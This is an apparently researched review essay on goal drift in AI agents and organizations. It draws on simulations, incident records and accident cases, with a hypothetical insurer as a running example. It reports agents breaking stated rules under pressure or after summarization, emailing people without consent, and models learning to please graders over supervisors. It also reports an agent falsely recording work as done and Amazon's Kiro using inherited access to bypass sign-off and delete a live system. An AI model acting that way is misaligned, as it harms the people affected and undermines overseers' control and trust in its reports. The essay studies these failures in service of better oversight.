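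Menon and colleagues also changed the owner's goal from profit to low emissions halfway through, after 15 quarters, by editing each agent's system prompt. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before. An insurer whose new management wants generous settlements could therefore edit its agent's instructions and find that the agent still refuses the same claims.

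### Which instructions give way first

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, coding agents each worked through 12 programming requests under a written rule, while comments in the code argued against it. The comments ranged from a colleague's tip to a notice about a regulator's audit. The agents were quicker to give up rules that opposed security or privacy than rules that protected them. For example, GPT-5 mini was told to favour speed by using a cached login instead of checking again. It followed this instruction at first, but by the ninth request it broke it in all 10 runs.

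The pattern varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke that rule. Grok also moved in the opposite direction on privacy. After comments said user records would be more useful with names included, it sent them out without removing the names. The researchers tested only three pairs of values, and some violations that occurred without pressure may have been mistakes. Still, the results suggest the direction of drift depends on a model's training as well as on what its owners measure. Claims agents with a strict rule about receipts, for example, might drift toward paying sympathetic claimants, which the dashboard would show as a rise in costs.

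Rules can also disappear from the text an agent can see. Agents that work for a long time periodically replace their history with a short summary, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested how this affects rules such as a ban on emailing outsiders. Chen ran 1,323 simulated sessions, each ending with a request that such a rule would forbid. In all but a comparison group, the agent had received the rule earlier in the session. None of the seven models broke a rule that was still fully visible, but after a summary they did so in 30 percent of sessions.

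Missing rule text caused the violations. On five of the models, agents never broke a rule that had survived summarizing, but broke 38 percent of those that had not. Violations of company-specific rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, which models often follow without instruction. Putting the rule back after each summary, which took about 47 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), brought violations back to zero. Rules in the system prompt were not lost because the software did not summarize it.

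A single summary is enough for an agent to lose a rule, so each loss is sudden. In a department with hundreds of agents, the change could still be gradual, because the agents would summarize at different times and lose a rule such as "phone the claimant before refusing for missing paperwork" one by one. Chen did not test a department of agents, but many small breakdowns could plausibly look like slow drift to its managers.

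Passing work between agents can weaken a rule too. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) compared passing one agent's firm restriction to the next agent directly with passing it through a rewritten handoff. A separate model found that the restriction never weakened when it was passed directly, but weakened in about 28 percent of cases when the handoff put a deadline ahead of it or left approval to someone later in the chain.

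### Widened searches and unlawful emails

The trading agents chose between two goals that obviously conflicted. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) gave an agent the more everyday task of emailing quarterly performance updates for a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff. The database held 415 contacts, with missing fields and conflicting duplicates like those in a real small firm's records. In the main version, only 14 people were eligible, because recipients had to be current clients and professional investors who had consented to marketing. Using personal data for marketing without consent is a criminal offence in Hong Kong.

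In some runs the agent's instructions stated these three conditions. In others they said only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting, which is how Voroshilov believes small firms usually set up such tools. A simulated manager then complained that there were too few recipients, but never named an ineligible group or gave permission to include one. Voroshilov recorded separately whether the agent searched for people outside the eligible group and whether it then emailed them.

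| Instructions | Pressure from the manager | Searched too widely | Emailed people outside the group as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated | None | 0 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 |
| Conditions stated | One request to broaden outreach | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Conditions stated | Three complaints | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Conditions stated | Six complaints | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Conditions not stated | Six complaints | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

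Voroshilov's abstract compares 2 breaching runs out of 15 with 13 out of 15, but the 2 come from runs with three complaints and the 13 from runs with six. With six complaints in both cases, the gap is still large, at 4 against 13. If the instructions made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about one comparison in 400.

In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, of whom 206 (94 percent) were outside the eligible group. The abstract says all 206 lacked demonstrable consent, but the detailed results show that only 131 did, or about 60 percent of recipients. The other 75 failed one of the other conditions. Flawed records caused a few improper emails even without pressure, and Voroshilov kept these separate from drift.

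Sustained pressure therefore widened the search in every run, but stating the conditions usually stopped the agent from acting on the results. The search log gave a much earlier sign of trouble than the emails did, but the sign was ambiguous because, with the conditions stated and six complaints, 11 of the 15 agents that searched too widely emailed nobody they should not have. Each email contained correct figures and suitable wording, so a compliance officer reading them one at a time would have approved them. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly describes goal drift in general as hard to catch in real time because it emerges from actions that each look plausible. An insurer could log the claims its agents consider refusing as well as the ones they refuse.

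Voroshilov also argues that agents give up whichever condition yields the most extra recipients, regardless of its legal weight. The evidence is mixed. In one version of the database, the agent dropped the consent condition in all 15 runs, expanding the pool from 8 people to 140. In the main version, it dropped the investor condition and kept consent, although dropping consent would have added more people. That choice fits an agent that treats consent as the more serious condition and gives it up only when dropping the investor condition would add few people.

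### Four controls and what the tests separate

Voroshilov then tested four controls that a small firm could set up without security engineers. "Purpose" shows the agent the authorized task at every turn. "Permission" restricts the search tool to eligible people. "Proof" logs what the agent was allowed to do and what it did. "Persistence" checks each action just before it happens and blocks it if it falls outside the purpose. All the runs in the table used six complaints and instructions that did not state the conditions.

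| Controls in force | Searched too widely | Blocked attempts | Emailed people outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 runs | No check in place | 13 of 15 runs |
| All four | 0 of 15 | None | 0 of 15 |
| Purpose, Proof and Persistence | 11 of 15 | None | 0 of 15 |
| Proof and Persistence | 15 of 15 | 2 to 12 per run | 0 of 15 |

Voroshilov concludes that each control is sufficient on its own. The tests support this only for Persistence, which ran alongside a log that does not change what the agent does. No test used Permission or Purpose alone. Permission would presumably work, since the agent cannot email people whose records it cannot retrieve. Purpose is more doubtful, because 4 of 15 agents broke the conditions when the instructions stated them once and no other control was in force. The agents with Purpose, Proof and Persistence never triggered the check, perhaps because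 Purpose repeats the task at every turn, but the tests did not compare repeating the task with stating it once.

Runs that relied on the final check also took more steps, 38 to 51 compared with 19 to 25 with all four controls. In two of them, the check repeatedly blocked the agent, and it reached nobody.

Voroshilov developed the controls and discloses a commercial interest in AI governance advice. The main tests used one DeepSeek model. A partial repeat with GPT-4o had only two runs, and in both the agent widened its search and stopped at the step limit. Voroshilov discarded 51 early runs because of faults in the simulation. One fault made searches return the most eligible contacts first, so an agent that searched too widely appeared harmless.

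These controls suit tasks whose limits a computer can check. For example, it can look up client status and consent in a database. Deciding whether a claim with a missing receipt is valid takes judgment, so an insurer could use these controls to block payments above a limit but not to block wrongful refusals.

### Rising targets and longer runs

In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) ran AI agents for 30 periods, with memory that carried over from one period to the next and performance targets that rose. Each run had a matched control whose target stayed at its initial level, to separate the effect of rising pressure from the effect of time. Some agents that followed the rules at first began to break them as targets rose.

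One-off tests show why a company might not anticipate this drift. In one test, a trading agent had a legal limit on the size of its position. All eight models refused every time a user explicitly asked them to exceed the limit, but two exceeded it in 92 and 94 percent of cases when given only a target for returns. Similarly, an insurer's agents could refuse direct requests to deny valid claims, yet deny them once the insurer set a target for closing times.

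Agents do not always decline smoothly in longer simulations. In Vending-Bench, agents run a simulated vending business for more than 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap*, capable models make a profit in most runs, but each sometimes collapses into a loop and seldom recovers. The collapses are not clearly linked to how full the model's memory is.

The longest simulation in calendar time is probably *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), in which agents lived in five simulated towns for 15 days. The towns had the same roles and rules but ran on different models, and one had a mixture. Some developed stable self-government, while at least one population collapsed. The towns had visibly diverged within the first week, which suggests that early behaviour may predict later behaviour, although the coding agents that began to break their rules only after several requests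 suggest otherwise. Agents also behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves. Each population had only one town, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the models and how much from chance.

### Teams of agents

The many agents in a claims department could together break a rule that none of them breaks alone. In a simulated customer service task in *EAIR* (2026), each agent could approve compensation of up to $20, and the total for the quarter had to stay within $40. The total exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those, each agent made only payments it was allowed to make. In about 69 percent of the overruns, the agent that crossed the cap could see the earlier total, but only one of the 48 runs contained an explicit acknowledgment of the cap. Stronger pressure raised average spending from about $63 to $72 but did not improve the success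 rate on the service target. A simple running total would have caught the overspending.

Teams of AI agents can also do better than single agents on the outcomes a business measures but worse on those it does not. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model on 12 consulting and software tasks. One task called for a policy on which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where saving money meant missing more cases. On average, teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics, which the researchers judged mainly by the published principles used to train the model.

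Teams of agents scored lower on ethics than single agents partly because they divided the work, and an agent with a narrow task tended to lose sight of ethical limits on the whole project. Also, when some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Refusals explained only part of the gap. In the consulting tasks with Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher after the researchers removed the proposals that refused the request. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams found the same gap.

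This looks like a trade-off between routine gains and hidden costs, and an insurer that split claims among specialist agents might face it. It differs from the lumberjack effect because no automation failed and nobody had to take over. The tasks were single projects, so the gap did not build up over time, and the researchers chose them because they set business goals against ethics.

### Models that follow their grader

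An agent's aim can also change during training, before it starts work. Developers train models on tasks that an automated grader scores, and a model may learn to pursue high scores instead of what its developers want. Both aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and leaders who preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

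A version of the model from early in training broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, models also increasingly favored the grader over users and developers, although the strength of the trend varied by test.

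The change happened during training, not in use, and developers normally add safety training before release, so the experiment does not show that claims agents would change their aims in service. It does complicate the earlier check of replacing closing time with an audited fairness score to see whether the agents' behaviour improved. Agents that pursue whatever they believe someone is scoring would also improve, but perhaps only on the claims they expected the auditor to see. If the audit sample were drawn at random and not marked in advance, they would have no reliable way to tell which claims would be audited.

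### Known goals, short runs and no overseer

In most of these experiments, the researchers specified the right answers in advance, such as which stocks suited the goal or which contacts had consented, so they could measure drift to two decimal places. Insurers have no such list of valid claims, so they cannot measure drift in the same way. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* reports that researchers have proposed several general measures of goal drift, but that none has become standard.

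The runs were also short. The 30 quarters of the trading test were 30 rounds of messages in a single session, and the coding agents received 12 requests. Nobody changed the policy wording, replaced half the suppliers or updated the underlying model, all of which could happen in a claims department within a year. Short tests could understate the problem. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) suggests that violation rates may be higher when agents keep working on a task they cannot finish than when they can stop. On the other hand, the pressure in the trading test was more explicit and persistent than it would be in most offices, and Menon and colleagues saw signs in some records that models had identified the situation as a test.

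No person had to oversee the agents in these simulations, which is their most serious gap for studying the trade-off between routine gains and failure costs. Researchers varied the model, the pressure and the instructions, but not how much of the work a human kept, so they could not measure any decline in human performance. The closest thing to an overseer was Voroshilov's simulated manager, who only asked for more recipients. When the agent asked whether to include a doubtful group of contacts, the manager's scripted reply left the decision to the agent.

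## Records of drift in working systems and organizations

Most of the simulated agents worked in a single session without supervision. Working systems run for months or years under people whose job is to notice trouble, so their records can show how drift behaves under supervision. However, most of these records begin only when somebody notices a problem. Four facts help in comparing a case of drift with a sudden breakdown: how long it ran, what the routine indicators showed in the meantime, what revealed it, and whether it ended in an event that forced people to act.

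### Drift in incident databases

Wang and colleagues coded 695 incidents from two public databases, which summarize publicly reported cases and link to news coverage. Three of their 12 kinds of failure develop over time. The agent's behaviour had drifted in 56 incidents, its permissions had expanded beyond their original purpose in 44, and people had come to depend on it too heavily in 54. An incident could count as more than one of these kinds.

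Of the 56 drift incidents, 43 involved low autonomy, meaning that a person took part at each step. In one, Microsoft's chatbot Tay adapted to what users wrote to it and was producing racist and antisemitic replies within sixteen hours of its release in 2016. In another, ChatGPT began to address people by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, even when they had switched off its memory. The other 13 involved high autonomy, where the agent made decisions and acted on them itself, as in the office vending business that gave away its stock.

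Drift accounts for 43 of the collection's 453 low-autonomy incidents (9.5 percent) and 13 of its 242 high-autonomy incidents (5.4 percent). This seems to count against the idea that more automation makes drift worse, though the gap in rates is smaller than the raw counts suggest. Even that gap may reflect who was watching. Someone who reads every reply will notice a change as small as an unfamiliar use of their name, while someone who sees only a monthly total will miss much larger changes. The high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later years, when the systems were more capable.

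Most of these drifts were fast. Tay's took sixteen hours and the vending business's took three weeks. The slower changes were in the people and permissions around an agent. One Tesla driver's supervision faded while his car did what it usually did. He had used the Autopilot system regularly for months, and had posted videos praising it, before the car drove under a tractor-trailer in 2016, killing him. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

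In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. It deleted and rebuilt part of a system, taking an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The public learned of both the fading supervision and the inherited access through a sudden failure.

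### What the databases leave out

A case of drift reaches a database only after somebody notices it, connects it to an AI system, and persuades a journalist that it matters. Five thousand wrongful refusals at the imagined insurer might produce no database entry, or a single one dated to the lawsuit.

Wang and colleagues also dropped 52 candidates because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. That rule is sensible for their purpose, but it excludes drift in its early months. They found candidates by searching for product names, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot". When they checked 280 of the 2,775 records this search had excluded, 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the relevant ones. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the omission affects the counts more than the classification.

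The entries in both databases also omit the agent's degree of autonomy, how many actions it took after the last human input, and whether anyone could have undone the result. Without those details, readers can seldom tell how long a problem had been building.

In April 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, gave an agent named Luna $100,000 to open and run a shop in San Francisco. Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote an attendance policy for the staff. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna did nothing for weeks because the handbook with the policy had disappeared from its memory, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). People had to tell Luna to look up its own rule, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, and it then dismissed the employee.

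*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the dismissal as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, also lists it, as *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026). The entry's AI-written summary covers the firing and the shop's financial losses but omits the weeks in which the rule had lapsed. The firing, which ended the lapse, was therefore better recorded than the lapse itself.

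Successful corrections are also missing from incident records. An insurer that finds its agents drifting in the third month and fixes the problem leaves no public record, and Wang and colleagues note that failures caught inside organizations rarely appear in the databases. Incident records therefore can't show how often drift ends well or badly.

### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

Accident investigators can interview witnesses and examine equipment, so their reports often reconstruct how an error grew. The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. The next evening it ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) puts the damage and lost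 revenue at about $7 million.

Less than an hour after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. It signaled the change with a beep of about a second and small letters on its display. The autopilot steered by the receiver's figures, but its designers had not programmed it to detect the switch. In a separate letter, the NTSB (1997) explained that the autopilot therefore stopped correcting for wind, current and sea, and an east-northeasterly wind slowly pushed the ship off its track.

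The failure was sudden, but the resulting error grew over about 34 hours, at an average of half a mile an hour.

All that time the routine indicators looked normal. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour from the same receiver, and the plots followed the planned route. The autopilot had an alarm set to sound if the GPS position and its own dead-reckoning estimate differed by more than 200 metres. With the antenna disconnected, both figures were dead-reckoning estimates, so they agreed until the ship hit the shoal. An alarm that compared the autopilot's estimate with a working second source would have sounded within about 15 minutes if the drift was steady. The bridge had such a source, the Loran-C radio navigation system, but the officers treated it as a backup in case GPS failed, and they didn't know that GPS had failed.

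Other clues appeared on the last evening. One officer saw a buoy on the radar close to where he expected the one at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, and mistook it for that buoy. Another officer told the captain he had seen the next buoy when he had not. Lookouts reported lights that did not fit the ship's supposed position. After more than a day of consistent plots, the officers trusted the plots over these clues.

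In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line, the NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first among the probable causes and also cited the company's failure to train them for it. This fits the lumberjack effect and the phone-screen experiment, in which people had a higher detection threshold when the aid had a better record. But one voyage is not enough to separate the effect of automation from that of poor training, and the investigators had no comparison group of ships with simpler bridges that had lost GPS.

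The error also did no harm until the ship reached shallow water, though the Royal Majesty was perhaps four miles off its track eight hours into the voyage. In a claims department, by contrast, every wrongful refusal harms somebody when it happens.

### A health score that measured cost

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing time and easier access to appointments. One widely used product harmed patients for years without breaking down. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and two colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. The software used patients' past insurance claims to predict the cost of their care in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients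 above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Cost is a plausible proxy for medical need because sick people use more care, but it also depends on how easily people can get care. In these records, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the software ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

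The software did well at the task it was built for. At a given score, Black and White patients went on to cost about the same, so the predictions would have looked fair when checked against later spending. Monitoring for growing prediction errors would have raised no alarm either. Doctors could use their own judgment about patients below the automatic threshold, but this corrected only a small part of the gap.

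The researchers found the problem by counting chronic illnesses in the medical records. They had the scores, the information used to produce them, and what later happened to the patients. Outsiders seldom get all three for commercial software.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients nationally and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer had the software predict a combination of health and cost, that excess fell by 84 percent. Journalists identified the product as Optum's. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, asking it either to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. Two US senators asked federal agencies and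 large insurers about similar tools. Optum replied that hospitals were supposed to consider more than predicted cost.

The study does not strictly document drift, because it compares patients over three years without testing whether the gap widened. The bias may have existed since the hospital first used the software, much like the two in a hundred valid claims that the insurer's agents were already refusing in January. The study does show that a function can fail to serve its owners' purpose for years, at a large scale, while passing its usual accuracy checks, and the bias would not have become news without the audit.

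### Damaged seals on the space shuttle

Space shuttle engineers could see their problem because they recovered and inspected the booster rockets after nearly every flight. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between booster segments against hot gas. The designers assumed that the gas would never damage the rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They investigated the cause, ran tests, concluded that a ring could lose more rubber than that and still seal the joint, and approved further flights.

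The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this pattern the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People accept a departure from the design because nothing bad follows, then judge the next departure against the one they accepted.

Damage to the rings became more common. The presidential commission that investigated the later accident counted one case in the joints between booster segments during the first nine flights, then damage on more than half of the missions from February 1984 onward. At that point engineers had raised the pressure of a leak test, which was probably blowing holes in the putty that shielded the rings. In July 1985 NASA formally restricted launches because of the rings, but it waived the restriction for every flight that followed.

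On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, argued against launching in the cold forecast for the next morning. Their managers overruled them. The shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died.

The drift had lasted a little over four years, during which 23 missions had returned safely. NASA officials also took reassurance from what they called a safety factor of three, since the deepest erosion had reached about a third of a ring's radius and a ring in a test had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, rejected this reasoning. The design allowed for no erosion, he argued, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

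Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures for dealing with anomalies, contrary to the popular view that they knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. At each review, following those procedures led them to classify the latest damage as an acceptable risk. An insurer's monthly review could lead managers to accept drift in the same way if they asked only whether September's refusals looked much like August's.

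Automation had little to do with these decisions, so the case is not evidence that more automation makes drift worse. The engineers had seen the damage from the beginning. The case suggests that detecting a deviation and treating it as a problem are separate steps, and that a long run of good outcomes can weaken the second.

### Shops run by AI agents

Anthropic has published two accounts of letting an AI agent run a small shop in its offices. In the earlier one, *Project Vend*, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in the San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Its instructions were to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages, while Andon Labs employees filled the shelves.

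Customers persuaded the agent to give them discount codes and free items, and it sold metal cubes below cost. An employee questioned the 25 percent staff discount, since nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

These losses were visible without an audit because the shop's net value fell over the month, with the steepest drop coming from one large purchase of metal cubes. The agent's pricing went wrong gradually, but it also failed abruptly on March 31, when it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then returned to normal, and Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

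Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the second account, covers newer models with better tools in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive" to make the shopkeeper more disciplined. Discounts then fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up the full price of an item, while a discount gave up only part of it. The executive denied more than 100 lenient requests and approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals.

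Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of the new executive, which would have looked successful if judged only by discounts. Anthropic also noted that the executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. A procedure that required the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before making an offer helped more. Some of the improvement also came from the customers, who had grown tired of pressing for deals.

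A few errors would not have appeared in the accounts. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, but they canceled the plan because a staff member happened to know that a 1958 US law bans onion futures and told them.

Andon Labs was also running agents in other companies' offices, with seven vending machines in all by August 2025. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent that acquired a new proxy when a customer asked it to put a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message. The agent appeared to prioritize those scores over profit. During a promotion, it sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and gave him 10 out of 10 on both scores. The agent estimated that filling all the promotion's orders would have cost about $493,000, against $40 of revenue. After someone asked whether the promotion made financial sense,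 the agent sought advice from Andon Labs and canceled the orders.

Andon Labs monitored its agents by having other AI models read their messages in short, overlapping stretches as they appeared. These monitors could spot an obviously harmful message but often lacked the context to tell whether a claim was true, so the company also periodically gave long extracts to a separate model. Longer extracts help reveal drift because some changes, such as the agents' increasingly grandiose language to one another, built up over many messages.

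The shop that Luna manages, Andon Labs' own successor to these experiments, has been losing money. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that its $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 by September 2026, and that screens in the shop displayed its sales to the dollar. These figures don't show how much the staff do to make up for the agent. One clerk sometimes ignores its instructions to stay on the sales floor, and said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. His good sense may hide the agent's mistakes from its owners, much as an autopilot can hide a failing engine from a pilot.

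Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson is more enthusiastic about the vending machines. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that after a year he did not think humans could do much better. But in a trial for the same magazine's journalists, an overloaded agent recorded items as obtained when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before it was due. An owner who relied on the agent's notes would have believed the work was done.

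Unlike the insurer's wrongful refusals, the errors in these shops cost the owners money, so the shops' experience is weak evidence of how long an insurer would take to notice its errors.

### Why organizations move toward danger

Safety researchers had explanations for slow decline long before companies deployed AI agents. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured an organization's work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the organization goes bankrupt, its staff are overloaded, or accidents happen, respectively. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff push it away from overload by looking for easier methods. Together these everyday pressures tend to move the work toward the accident boundary.

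In Rasmussen's account, extra safety measures can hide drift. Where several defences guard against the same accident, weakening one has no visible effect, so nobody learns how little protection is left. When an accident happens, investigators find somebody's error. Rasmussen thought that if that person had acted differently, some other ordinary variation would probably have set off the accident at another time.

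The model fits the claims department fairly well. The owners want a lower cost per claim and the few remaining adjusters want fewer files to review, so both would welcome agents that settle more claims without asking. The boundary on the other side might be a regulator's investigation or a class action, and nobody knows how close it is. AI may also make the drift more uniform, since human adjusters take different shortcuts, while Anthropic warns that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons.

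Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational scholar, described a different mechanism in *Friendly Fire* (2000). In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Written orders required fighters to check the area before other aircraft entered it. Helicopter crews had long been flying in without waiting because they had tasks to complete, and they used a different radio frequency from the fighters. Snook calls this slow separation of local practice from written rules "practical drift".

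The mismatch did little harm for most of three years because the groups seldom depended closely on one another. On the day of the shooting they did, and each assumed the others were following the original rules.

In Snook's account, drift can happen without pressure to cut costs. Each group adapts sensibly to its own work, and the danger comes from mismatches between groups. An insurer that divided its claims among specialist agents could drift this way if, for example, the agents that read documents began marking doubtful receipts as "missing" while the agents that decide claims still took the word literally. Snook also thought that accidents restart the process, because leaders respond with tighter rules that fit daily work badly, and people begin to work around them again.

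### Whether drift always ends in a failure

Rasmussen, Vaughan and Snook all based their accounts of drift largely on disasters. Studies that start from accidents can't show how often drift leads to one, so these accounts don't establish that drift continues until something breaks, although together they can easily give that impression.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 factories drift from their safety rules. Over ten years, 12 of those 600 have a serious accident, and so do 2 of the other 400. Someone who studies the 14 accidents will find drift behind 12 of them, or 86 percent. Drift makes an accident four times as likely in this example, but 98 percent of the drifting factories had none, and the accident files contain nothing about them.

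The engineers who discussed Challenger's launch made a similar mistake with their own data. They looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit, and saw no clear pattern. The commission later added the undamaged flights, which supplied the evidence that cold was dangerous. Only three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above had damage, compared with all four flights at 63 degrees or below.

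Some researchers have deliberately collected uneventful cases. In *On error management*, Robert Helmreich (2000) reported what observers in airline cockpits recorded during ordinary flights. More than half of the errors were deliberate departures from procedure, and only about 2 percent of those departures had any consequence. In *Violations and migrations in health care*, René Amalberti and colleagues (2006) argue that medical practice often moves beyond the official rules and then settles in a zone that staff and managers tolerate. Both works suggest that drift can level off, but neither followed the same workplaces long enough to rule out a later accident.

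That last problem makes the strong claim almost impossible to refute. If a hospital has drifted for ten years without a disaster, a believer can always reply that the disaster has not happened yet. The claim can be tested only if it predicts an accident within a set period, such as five years, and if organizations that drifted are compared with ones that did not.

Whether drift ends in an event may depend more on how it does harm than on how far it goes. The officers of the Royal Majesty and the shuttle engineers were using up a safety margin. Their deviations hurt nobody until the water was too shallow or the seal gave way, and then the whole loss came at once. The health score had no such margin, so each mistaken ranking could deprive one patient of some care, and the thousandth mistake was no more dramatic than the first. Harm of this kind becomes an event only if someone outside adds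 up the cases and publishes the total, which may never happen.

Claims handling and hiring mostly do harm in the second way, one refused claimant or rejected applicant at a time. Purchasing can do harm in both ways. Agents that accept gradually worse goods cause steady small losses, but agents that move every order to the cheapest supplier over time may cause no loss until that supplier fails.

| Case | How long it ran | Routine indicators | What revealed it | Did it end in an event? |
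|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | About 34 hours | Hourly positions on the planned route | The grounding | Yes |
| Health-risk score | At least three years | Accurate predictions of cost | Outside researchers who counted illnesses | No |
| Challenger's booster seals | Just over four years | 23 safe flights and a calculated safety margin | Inspections, to the engineers; the accident, to everyone else | Yes |
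| Project Vend, first phase | About a month | Falling net value | The shop's accounts | No |
| Project Vend, second phase | Several months | Fewer discounts and rising profits | A count of refunds and store credits | No |

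## Evidence on correcting drift once it has set in

Suppose that in the twentieth month someone at the insurer finds that the agents refuse 7 percent of valid claims, up from 2 percent at the start. To recover, staff have to notice the problem, find when it began, decide what the agents should have been doing, stop or redirect them, undo the accumulated effects, and keep claims moving in the meantime. After the file format changed, staff did all of this within days. Experiments on operators mostly measure how people notice a fault and take over, so there is less evidence on the other steps.

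### Waiting for complaints or going to look

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress can oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor agencies, and responds when they object. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, such a system needs access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court, and help for people to act together.

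Fire-alarm oversight takes Congress little effort because the people affected do the monitoring. McCubbins and Schwartz therefore argued that relying on it is not necessarily a neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's oversight manual (2026) still has a section on the distinction between police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight.

The insurer's complaints line is a fire alarm, meaning it relies on claimants to report errors. It worked well when the agents paid a few hundred dollars for wrecked cars. Under drift, a claimant refused over a missing receipt does not know that the refusal was wrong, and cannot know that the insurer would have paid in January. A rejected job applicant knows even less, having never seen the other applications. Drift in purchasing is easier to detect because the owners bear the loss and can compare prices.

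An insurer could make complaints a better warning of drift by publishing its refusal rates and telling each claimant which document would have changed the decision. That would help people who suspect a mistake, but people who think the refusal was fair still wouldn't complain.

Police patrols, such as monthly audits, don't depend on the victims, but they need paid staff. Suppose the department receives 10,000 valid and 2,000 invalid claims a month, and an adjuster can decide eight a day, or about 160 a month. A monthly audit that includes 400 valid claims would then cover about 480 files and occupy three adjusters full time. In the first month they would find about eight wrongful refusals.

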